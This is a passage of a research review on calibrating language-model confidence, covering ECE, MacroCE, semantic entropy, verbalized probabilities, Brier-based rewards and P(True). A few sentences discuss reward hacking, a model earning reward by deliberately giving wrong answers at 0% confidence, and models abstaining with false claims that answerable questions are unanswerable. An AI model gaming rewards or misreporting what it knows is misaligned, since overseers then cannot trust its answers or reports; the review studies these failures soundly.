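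Si, Min and colleagues (2022) showed in *Re-Examining Calibration* that something close to this happens in practice. Their system searched Wikipedia and selected a span from the passages it found. They trained it on Natural Questions and tested it on HotpotQA, where it got 24.5% of questions right and was usually far too confident. Temperature scaling sharply lowered its ECE by moving every confidence score to between 10% and 50%. But right and wrong answers were mixed together throughout that range, so a user could not tell which to trust.

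Replacing every confidence score with the system's accuracy on a development set gave the lowest ECE, 2.0% on Natural Questions and 11.3% on HotpotQA. Temperature scaling gave 4.7% and 13.7%.

Si and colleagues proposed a different score, MacroCE, which is the mean of two averages: the shortfall from 100% confidence on right answers and the confidence on wrong ones. A system that gives every answer the same confidence scores 50%, whatever that confidence is. It can improve on that only by being more confident, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

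They also proposed a method, ConsCal, which compares the answers of five copies of the model saved at different points in training. If enough copies agree with the final one, ConsCal assigns its answer 100% confidence, and otherwise 0%. In one case, the final copy answered with 93% confidence that Neil Diamond sang a song in the film *Pulp Fiction*. Earlier copies had correctly named the band Urge Overkill, so ConsCal gave the final answer 0%.

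To find out which confidence scores help people, Si and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. Each group of five saw a different kind of score or none. F1 here combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the volunteers accepted.

| Confidence shown | ECE | MacroCE | F1 of people's judgements |
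|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.46 |
| Uncorrected | 30.4% | 44.5% | 0.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.7% | 42.5% | 0.54 |
| ConsCal | 33.1% | 31.7% | 0.58 |

ConsCal helped most despite having the worst ECE. Temperature scaling also helped, so its lower ECE did correspond to some benefit. The groups were small, and the volunteers agreed with one another only moderately.

MacroCE also has a weakness, because its penalties grow in proportion to confidence. A system scores best by giving 100% to every answer whose chance of being right is above the system's overall accuracy, and 0% to the others. A system that is right 35% of the time would therefore do best to give 100% confidence to an answer with a 40% chance of being right. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some uses need intermediate scores. MacroCE measures how well a system separates right answers from wrong ones, and it would mislead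 a developer who wants to set a confidence threshold based on how serious an error would be.

Si and colleagues tested models that select answer spans, so their results do not show how much temperature scaling helps models that generate answers. But the flaw they found is in ECE, which Jiang and colleagues also relied on.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Jiang and colleagues left out questions with free-form answers because paraphrases of the right answer made grading hard. Such questions also have no list of candidate answers to normalize over.

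In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) generated candidate answers by sampling from the model several times, choosing each token at random according to its probability. They then grouped the answers that meant the same thing. Two answers went into the same group if a smaller language model classified each as following from the other, given the question. By this test, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equivalent as answers to "What is the capital of France?" These classifications matched human labels on 92.7% of the examples checked from TriviaQA and 95.5% of those from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages.

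They then added up the probabilities within each group and computed the entropy of the totals:

semantic entropy = −sum over meanings of p × log p.

The entropy over meanings is 0 if all the probability falls on one meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over the three texts is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Grouping the first two answers by meaning gives them a combined probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

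Kuhn and colleagues tested this on OPT, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers per question. When OPT got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten answers had 3.9 different meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, and did better than entropy over the texts. Even counting the different meanings worked fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66.

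Long answers still contribute more to the entropy because they have low probabilities, so researchers often divide an answer's log probability by its number of tokens. This made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short.

Semantic entropy solves much of the paraphrase problem without labelled data or further training, but the model must write several answers to each question. It also measures only whether the answers agree, so a model that repeats the same mistake ten times has an entropy of 0, the same as one that gives the right answer ten times. Because entropy is not a probability of being right, a developer still needs labelled questions to choose a threshold.

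Kuhn and colleagues considered calibration scores unsuitable for free-form answers because computing them would require the total probability of all possible wordings of an answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimated that total by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. The share of responses in the largest group served as the model's confidence in that meaning. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

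In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, base models, which have had only their initial training on text, were nearly always well calibrated by this measure. It made little difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose a model puts 70% probability on its favoured meaning across a set of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording with that meaning would reduce the loss, so training should remove the gap if the change is easy to learn. The model has to make this change from the first token onwards, so it must already have information about which meaning its answer is likely to have. They fully prove only part of this argument, but its predictions about where calibration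 would fail were correct.

Calibration can fail in step-by-step reasoning, where the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned in steps became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. Further training that rewards preferred responses, rather than text prediction, often made models overconfident.

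### Token probabilities in newer models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) directly measured how later training affects token probabilities. They gave MMLU questions to six open models and used the probabilities of the letters A to D as confidence. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. They also tested the tuned version with its chat template, the formatting that marks text as the user's or the assistant's. The table shows ECE.

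| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 2.7 points to ECE. In every family the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one, as Jiang and colleagues had found with UnifiedQA.

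It is safer to compare these values with one another than with UnifiedQA's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, as Jiang and colleagues did, but one of their results doesn't seem to fit that method. With its chat template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of questions correctly and had a reported ECE of 0.421. At that accuracy, complete certainty would give an ECE of only about 0.21 over all four options, but about 0.42 if only the chosen answers counted.

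Instruction tuning can sometimes improve calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports a test in which models wrote out the purpose of a user's request, with the probability of the whole text used as the confidence. The tuned version was better calibrated in three of eight pairs of models and less well calibrated in five. For Qwen2.5 3B, tuning reduced ECE from 0.220 to 0.085. The test used only 500 requests from one dataset, but it suggests that the effect of tuning depends on the model and the task. A developer should therefore measure calibration on the version that users will get and the kind of question they will ask.

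## Teaching a model to state its uncertainty in words

Most chatbot users see a model's text but not its token probabilities. They judge an answer partly by how it sounds, and "Obviously, it's Paris" sounds more reliable than "I'm not sure, but maybe Paris". Some researchers therefore trained models to express uncertainty in the text itself. These models either use such phrases or give a verbalized probability, which is a written confidence level such as "61%" or "medium".

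### Doubt in a chatbot's wording

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot for casual conversation. When asked which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone, it chose feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material".

In one study, BlenderBot answered TriviaQA questions without supporting passages, and people labelled each reply for correctness and for whether it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or sounded sure. BlenderBot got about 5% of the questions right. Of its 3,793 replies in the final test, 1,062 sounded sure, but only 13.7% of those were correct.

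Mielke and colleagues first trained a calibrator to estimate whether a reply from BlenderBot was right. The calibrator used BlenderBot's internal states, the numbers that the network computes as it processes the question and writes the reply. They trained it on BlenderBot's replies to 50,000 questions. A program marked each reply right if it contained an accepted answer.

The calibrator's ECE was 0.018, but giving every reply a 5% chance of being correct would also bring ECE close to zero. A better guide is the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. The calibrator's log loss was 0.165, compared with about 0.19 for always guessing BlenderBot's overall accuracy. Its estimates therefore contained only a little information about individual replies.

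A separate BERT model that read only the words had a log loss of 0.164, so predicting BlenderBot's errors did not require access to its internal states. Mielke and colleagues suggest that BERT learned which kinds of question are hard for the chatbot, such as "who" or "which" questions.

They then fine-tuned BlenderBot to respond to control tokens, extra symbols in the input that specify how confident the reply should sound. After the first round of training, these tokens often changed the answer as well as the tone. With the token for a confident reply, only 57% of BlenderBot's right answers stayed right. In a second round, the model also received its original reply and a token for keeping the content, and 88% stayed right.

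The finished system replied confidently if the calibrator put the chance of a right answer above 37.5%, and expressed doubt otherwise. The share of confident replies that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72. The number of replies that were both confident and right therefore fell from about 145 to about 28. In selective prediction terms, coverage fell sharply, and the risk, or share of confident replies that were wrong, was still 61%. Mielke and colleagues consider the fall in confident replies unavoidable for a chatbot that is so rarely right.

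Unlike a system that abstains, this one still gives an answer. When asked what type of animal a frogmouth is, it replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." A frogmouth is a bird. The original chatbot had given an equally wrong answer without hedging.

### Honesty as a reason for calibration

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked whether GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, could learn to express calibrated confidence in its answers and still do so on new kinds of question. They credit Gwern Branwen with showing in 2020 that GPT-3 could express uncertainty about simple trivia questions if the prompt contained instructions and a few examples.

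Like Mielke and colleagues, they wanted users to know how far to trust a statement. They add that calibration also matters for statements nobody can yet check, such as economic forecasts and answers to open problems in science. They also had a reason from alignment research. They describe their training as one part of making models honest and cite three works from 2021 on that aim: *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by Askell and colleagues, *Truthful AI* by Evans and colleagues, and Paul Christiano's report on eliciting latent knowledge.

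Lin and colleagues define a model as honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and does not misrepresent its internal states. If such a model had false beliefs or harmful aims, people could learn about them from the model in time to act. Confidence is a convenient place to start because researchers can check whether the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

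A model could be calibrated without being honest in this sense, by imitating a well-calibrated person. Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic partly for this reason. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions such as "2 × 3 × 7 = ?", so human expressions of confidence would be a poor guide to its chance of being right.

### CalibratedMath

The test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 arithmetic tasks in three groups:

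- Add-subtract has seven tasks, including addition, subtraction, rounding and continuing a sequence.
- Multiply-divide has eight, including division, remainders and percentages.
- Multi-answer has six, with questions such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", which have several right answers.

Each task has sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits or in how the numbers are written. Lin and colleagues trained on Add-subtract and tested on Multiply-divide and Multi-answer. Multiply-divide was slightly harder for GPT-3 than Add-subtract, but Multi-answer was much easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on Add-subtract. A model that had learned the typical confidence for the training questions would therefore be far too unsure on Multi-answer.

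They used the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Smaller models were so bad at arithmetic that they could have been reasonably calibrated by stating 0% confidence in every answer.

Lin and colleagues created the training labels by having GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each Add-subtract sub-task, about 10,000 in all. They used its accuracy on each sub-task as the confidence label for every answer in it. If GPT-3 got 44% of a sub-task right, the model learned to write "44%" whether its answer was right or wrong. They acknowledge that such labels can be unsuitable for individual questions. For example, the answer to 10 × 10 might get a low label because most multiplications of two-digit numbers are hard for GPT-3.

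They compared three kinds of probability, keeping GPT-3's original answers fixed:

- The verbalized probability is the confidence the fine-tuned model writes after the answer.
- The answer logit is the normalized probability of the answer's text, and needs no training.
- The indirect logit is the probability of the token "True" after the question and answer. For this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on whether each individual answer was right. It is close to the P(True) of Kadavath and colleagues.

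The fourth method was a constant guess, the single probability that scored best on the training set. The table shows the squared error, which is the Brier score as a percentage, and the MAD, a calibration error like ECE but with the same number of answers in every bin. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: MAD | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: MAD |
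|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Lin and colleagues overstate their results when they write that verbalized probability "generalizes well to both eval sets". It was clearly the best method on Multi-answer, though still underconfident. On Multiply-divide, its squared error was no better than that of the constant guess, and its MAD was the worst of the four methods. Both logit methods had a much lower squared error there, but only the indirect logit also had a lower MAD than the constant guess.

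Yet the percentages contained information about which answers were right, even on Multiply-divide. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a remainder that changing the confidence values cannot reduce. For the constant guess, the calibration part is the square of its MAD, leaving a remainder of 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. For the verbalized percentages, the calibration part is at least the square of the MAD, so the remainder is at most 19.3 and 11.9. These remainders are lower because the model had learned to some degree which questions GPT-3 was likely to get right, but on Multiply-divide its poor calibration cancelled out the benefit.

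The answer logit probably fails on Multi-answer because the model divides its probability among many right answers. A model that spreads its probability over all the primes below 100, for example, gives each one a low probability. Lin and colleagues attribute the indirect logit's poor result on Multi-answer to overfitting.

They also reversed the experiment by training on Multiply-divide. On Multi-answer, verbalized probability again had the lowest squared error, at 30.5 for words and 36.3 for percentages, compared with 37.4 for the answer logit and 40.1 for the constant guess. On Add-subtract, where each question has one right answer, the untrained answer logit was best at 15.5, compared with 17.0 for verbalized percentages. In both directions, verbalized probability did best on questions with several right answers, and the answer logit did best on questions with one.

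### Words that could be any words

In another version of the experiment, the model wrote one of five words instead of a percentage, and each word stood for a 20-point range. Lin and colleagues first tried the ordered labels "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", then the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". The names worked very slightly better, so the researchers used them throughout.

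The results for words therefore do not depend on GPT-3 understanding what "high confidence" means. It had learned a code of five labels, and the order implied by their English meanings gave it no advantage. The percentages may have worked similarly. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the fine-tuned model wrote a number such as "96%" only if that exact number had appeared in its training data.

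When the model expressed its confidence in words, the squared error was 29.0 on Multi-answer and 12.7 on Multiply-divide. Words did worse than percentages on Multi-answer but better on Multiply-divide, where they also did better than the constant guess.

### Did GPT-3 report its own uncertainty?

Lin and colleagues claim that GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty it already had. One of two simpler explanations they tested is that it had merely learned to write out its answer logit. This doesn't fit the results on Multi-answer, where the verbalized probabilities did much better than the logit. On Multiply-divide, the two methods' errors across sub-tasks were only moderately correlated.

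The other explanation is that it had learned rules of thumb, such as giving low confidence when the numbers are long. To test this, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe, which predicts whether an answer is right from a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, a numerical representation of the question and answer. The embedding came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to compare meanings. The next table compares both with the word version of verbalized probability.

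| Method | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: MAD | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Rules of thumb | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

The rules of thumb did clearly worse on Multiply-divide but came close in squared error on Multi-answer. The probe did better than the constant guess on both sets, so the embeddings contained some information about whether an answer was right. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 had useful features before they trained it to state its confidence.

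Lin and colleagues' other evidence comes from prompting GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They put up to 50 labelled examples from Add-subtract in the prompt and averaged the model's five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability. Calibration was poor with few examples and began to improve at about 25. With 50, it was close to that of the model fine-tuned on about 2,700. Fifty examples cover only a tiny part of the test suite, so they argue that GPT-3 could hardly have learned new features from them and must have used features it already had.

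These results make it likely that GPT-3 used more than digits and operators, but they don't show that its confidence depended on the particular answer. Because every answer in a sub-task had the same label, a model could match the labels perfectly by learning which kinds of question GPT-3 tends to get wrong. A separate model could learn this from enough of GPT-3's graded answers, as BERT did for BlenderBot. A stronger test would compare GPT-3's stated confidence in right and wrong answers within one sub-task.

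Lin and colleagues stopped training early because the squared error on individual training questions stopped falling, and sometimes rose, while the model's confidence was still getting closer to the sub-task labels. If its confidence had depended only on the sub-task, getting closer to the labels should have reduced that error too. The model may therefore have had some information about individual answers, which training on the labels was teaching it to ignore.

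In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the question more directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model TriviaQA questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose a confidence level. They then altered its internal states at particular positions in the text.

The important position was the line break right after the answer, before any request for a confidence level. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's internal state there with one from a low-confidence question, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. A replacement from another high-confidence question had no such effect. With a short prompt, preventing Gemma from using the line-break position when it wrote its confidence changed the stated level about 21% of the time. Blocking its access to the question and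 answer instead changed the level about 10% of the time, no more than a control. Gemma therefore seems to form an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieve it when asked for its confidence.

The assessment also reflected more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the internal state after the answer explained 38%. This supports Lin and colleagues' view that a model can report something other than its logits, although Gemma is a different model and had no special training for the task.

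However, Gemma's stated confidence, though a richer signal, predicted whether its answers were right slightly less well than its average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

### Overconfidence without training

Lin and colleagues expected that language models would need fine-tuning to state calibrated probabilities, partly because human text offers poor examples of them. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) later gave more evidence for this in *Navigating the Grey Area*. They added phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's" after trivia questions and let GPT-3 complete the answer. With that phrase, GPT-3 answered only 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Across several datasets, accuracy averaged 47% after phrases of doubt and 40% after phrases of certainty.

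The experiment shows that GPT-3 had not learned to connect the numbers in these phrases with how often statements containing them are true. It does not measure the model's own confidence, because the researchers supplied the phrases. Zhou and colleagues looked for the reason in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. In its text from question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" were more than twice as common in questions (for example, "I'm sure it's a simple error") as in answers. They also examined 100 uses of "100%", of which 44 were negated and only three expressed complete certainty.

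Later chatbots readily state a percentage, but it is often too high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report two earlier findings about stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues found that models are overconfident when they state their confidence, while Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. Both can be true because stated confidence can be too high and still match a model's accuracy better than its token probabilities do.

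Small models can be very bad at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests of instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for a percentage, they stated nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. On questions where the stated confidence was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, linear probes on the same models' internal states had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, so the models contained useful information that they didn't express in their text.

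Gemma 3 27B did better in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, with an ECE of 0.12. Its size may have helped, and so may the prompt, which asked for a worded category instead of a percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt with ten such categories, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%. Unlike Lin and colleagues' arbitrary names, these are ordinary phrases, and the prompt states the range each one covers.

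### Calibrated paragraphs

A single percentage can express confidence in a short answer, but a biography or a medical note makes many claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Llama 2 7B was trained in two steps to state its confidence in its claims. First, it wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second language model combined them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the summary would give those percentages as the likelihoods. Llama then learned to write such summaries itself.

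The second step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Llama wrote a paragraph on the topic of a TriviaQA question without receiving the question. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right one. The reward was about −0.1 if the reader assigned the right answer a probability of 90%, and about −2.3 if it assigned 10%.

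Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's text than from the text of Llama versions trained only to be factual, and accuracy was as good or better. This held for human and simulated readers on TriviaQA, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Band and colleagues told all readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply to people who rely entirely on the text.

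The model also wrote calibrated biographies, a task it had not been trained on. In one about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it gave 75% confidence to the claim that he had been chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. Accuracy on this task should be read with some caution because, as Band and colleagues note, their models made more vague claims, which are easier to get right and still count towards accuracy.

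### Rewards based on scoring rules

Lin and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning because it was easier with OpenAI's software, but they suggested that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled. It would only require labels for whether each answer was right, not the model's accuracy on each sub-task.

Several groups took up the suggestion. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) had a model state its confidence in an answer it had already written and rewarded it using a logarithmic score. *ConfTuner* (2025) kept supervised fine-tuning but replaced the labels with a loss based on the Brier score. It proves that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence token closest to its true chance of being right.

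Damani and colleagues trained the answer and the confidence together. The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. They subtracted the Brier score:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is the usual reward of 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence.

One might worry that a model would game this reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score alone, that would earn the maximum. But if an answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of the combined reward is

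p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, less than the expected reward for any answer that might be right and is given with honest confidence.

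Damani and colleagues show that an ordinary logarithmic score lacks this advantage because its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the choice between answering and abstaining. For a threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is at least t, and t is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a right answer scores q − q²/2 on average and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which are the values of the combined reward. Training a model on this reward therefore optimizes it for users with every tolerance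 for error, weighted equally.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the necessary paragraphs. The table shows results on new questions of the same kind and average results over six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science. The classifier is a calibrator, a second model of the same size trained to judge the answers of the model trained with the ordinary reward.

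| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

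The model trained with the ordinary reward seems to have stated about 100% confidence for nearly every answer, since its ECE on HotpotQA equals its share of wrong answers, 37%, and its AUROC is at chance. Training with the combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. The resulting AUROC of 0.69 is more modest. In nearly a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer still had lower confidence.

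The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, and this alone could have explained the improvement. But when the model trained with the ordinary reward was asked for the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. The reward therefore mattered much more than the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

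The advantage over a separate classifier was less consistent when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics. On new mathematics problems, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar datasets, the classifier did worse, with an ECE of 0.33 compared with 0.25. It also requires running a second large model.

Unfamiliar questions remain the main difficulty, as they were for Kamath and colleagues' calibrator and for GPT-3 on CalibratedMath. Damani and colleagues report that calibration error outside the training domain is often still high. When they sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so the stated probabilities added up to more than 100%.

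## Asking a model whether its answer is right and whether it knows

Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write out its confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* in July 2022. They used token probabilities, but had the model judge whether a proposed answer was true or, in another method, predict whether it would be able to answer. Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and, except in one experiment, had received only their initial training on text.

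Kadavath and colleagues had the long-term aim of training honest AI systems. They reasoned that a system must recognize what it does and does not know before it can report its confidence accurately. They began by studying calibration on multiple-choice questions.

### Calibration with lettered options

Each prompt contained a question, options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer". The model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that option's letter. Because each letter is a single token, scoring the letter avoids the usual problems with an answer's length and wording.

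In this format the largest model was well calibrated on MMLU and on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. It was also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit false answers, and on LogiQA, a reasoning test that was difficult for the models. Calibration almost always improved with model size. It also improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) instead of none (zero-shot).

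The BIG Bench curves pool many tasks, so calibration errors on different tasks can cancel out. Kadavath and colleagues also plotted tasks separately, and calibration was fairly bad on some of the larger ones. They found no clear relationship between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

A model can be calibrated on multiple-choice questions just by comparing the options with one another. To test whether it could judge each option on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". If right answers are spread evenly over four positions, that option is then right for about a quarter of the questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration for the last option became much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not help.

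Some later models have the opposite problem with a similar option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. Without that option, the models answered about 66% of the same questions correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they described the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. Abstaining at 66% accuracy can be the right policy, for example if the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one. But the models' explanation was wrong, and their use of "Unknown" was a poor guide to what they could answer.

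### A model trained on human feedback

Developers often train chatbots further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes them more likely to give responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested such a model. Its probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

They expected some miscalibration because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 76% and 24%. If further training multiplies the difference between their scores by 2.5, the probabilities become about 95% and 5%. Dividing the scores by 2.5 restores the original probabilities.

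This works only if training has stretched most of the scores by a similar factor. Here one temperature worked for three tests, whereas Desai and Durrett found that BERT needed very different temperatures for familiar and unfamiliar data. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct. Newer models still have the underlying problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models in 2026 and found that instruction tuning raised the ECE of all six.

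### Why Jiang and colleagues found poor calibration

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that UnifiedQA was poorly calibrated on MMLU, with an expected calibration error of 0.222 before any correction.

The answer format probably matters. Jiang and colleagues used the probability of each option's full text, while Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used the probability of a letter. The Anthropic researchers also tried BIG Bench's default format, in which the options have no letters and the model must write out its choice in full. Their models were less calibrated in that format, so part of the benefit came from the letters.

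UnifiedQA had also been trained further on question-answering datasets, which may have made it overconfident. It was smaller, with at most 11 billion parameters, and larger models were better calibrated in both studies. Kadavath and colleagues often added five solved examples to the prompt. These came from the same test, so they matched the test questions more closely than a developer could expect examples to match real users' questions.

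The choice of which answers to bin cannot explain why Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration than Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues calculated expected calibration error (ECE) over every candidate answer, which makes miscalibration look milder. Kadavath and colleagues used only the top option for their ECE, which they note gives a higher value, though they included every option in their calibration curves.

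Their experiments show that format, solved examples and model size all affect calibration. But the experiments used only Anthropic's own models and did not vary training on question-answering datasets, so they do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap between the studies.

### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Open-ended questions have no list of options, but a developer can use a multiple-choice question to have the model judge its own answer. The model first answers the open-ended question. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the model's answer as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

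Kadavath and colleagues first tried this format on answers that people had written. They paired each BIG Bench question with its right answer and with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

They then had the models judge their own answers on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs). The models sampled each answer from their unaltered token probabilities.

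It was harder for models to judge their own answers than answers people had written. If a model writes a wrong answer, it has usually already given that answer some probability, whereas a random wrong option may be easy to reject. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size. A model has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text in its prompt, so P(True) estimates whether a statement is true and need not depend on who made it.

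Without solved examples from the task, P(True) partly separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. It was often close to 50%, and almost all arithmetic answers scored above 50% whether they were right or not. These results are only loosely "zero-shot" because the prompt included six examples on mixed subjects. With 20 examples from the same task, calibration became reasonably good, but the ranking of answers, measured by AUROC, improved much less.

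The model also did better when it saw five of its own sampled answers to a question before judging one of them. In Kadavath and colleagues' example, the question is "Who was the third president of the United States?" The samples are Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model must judge "James Monroe".

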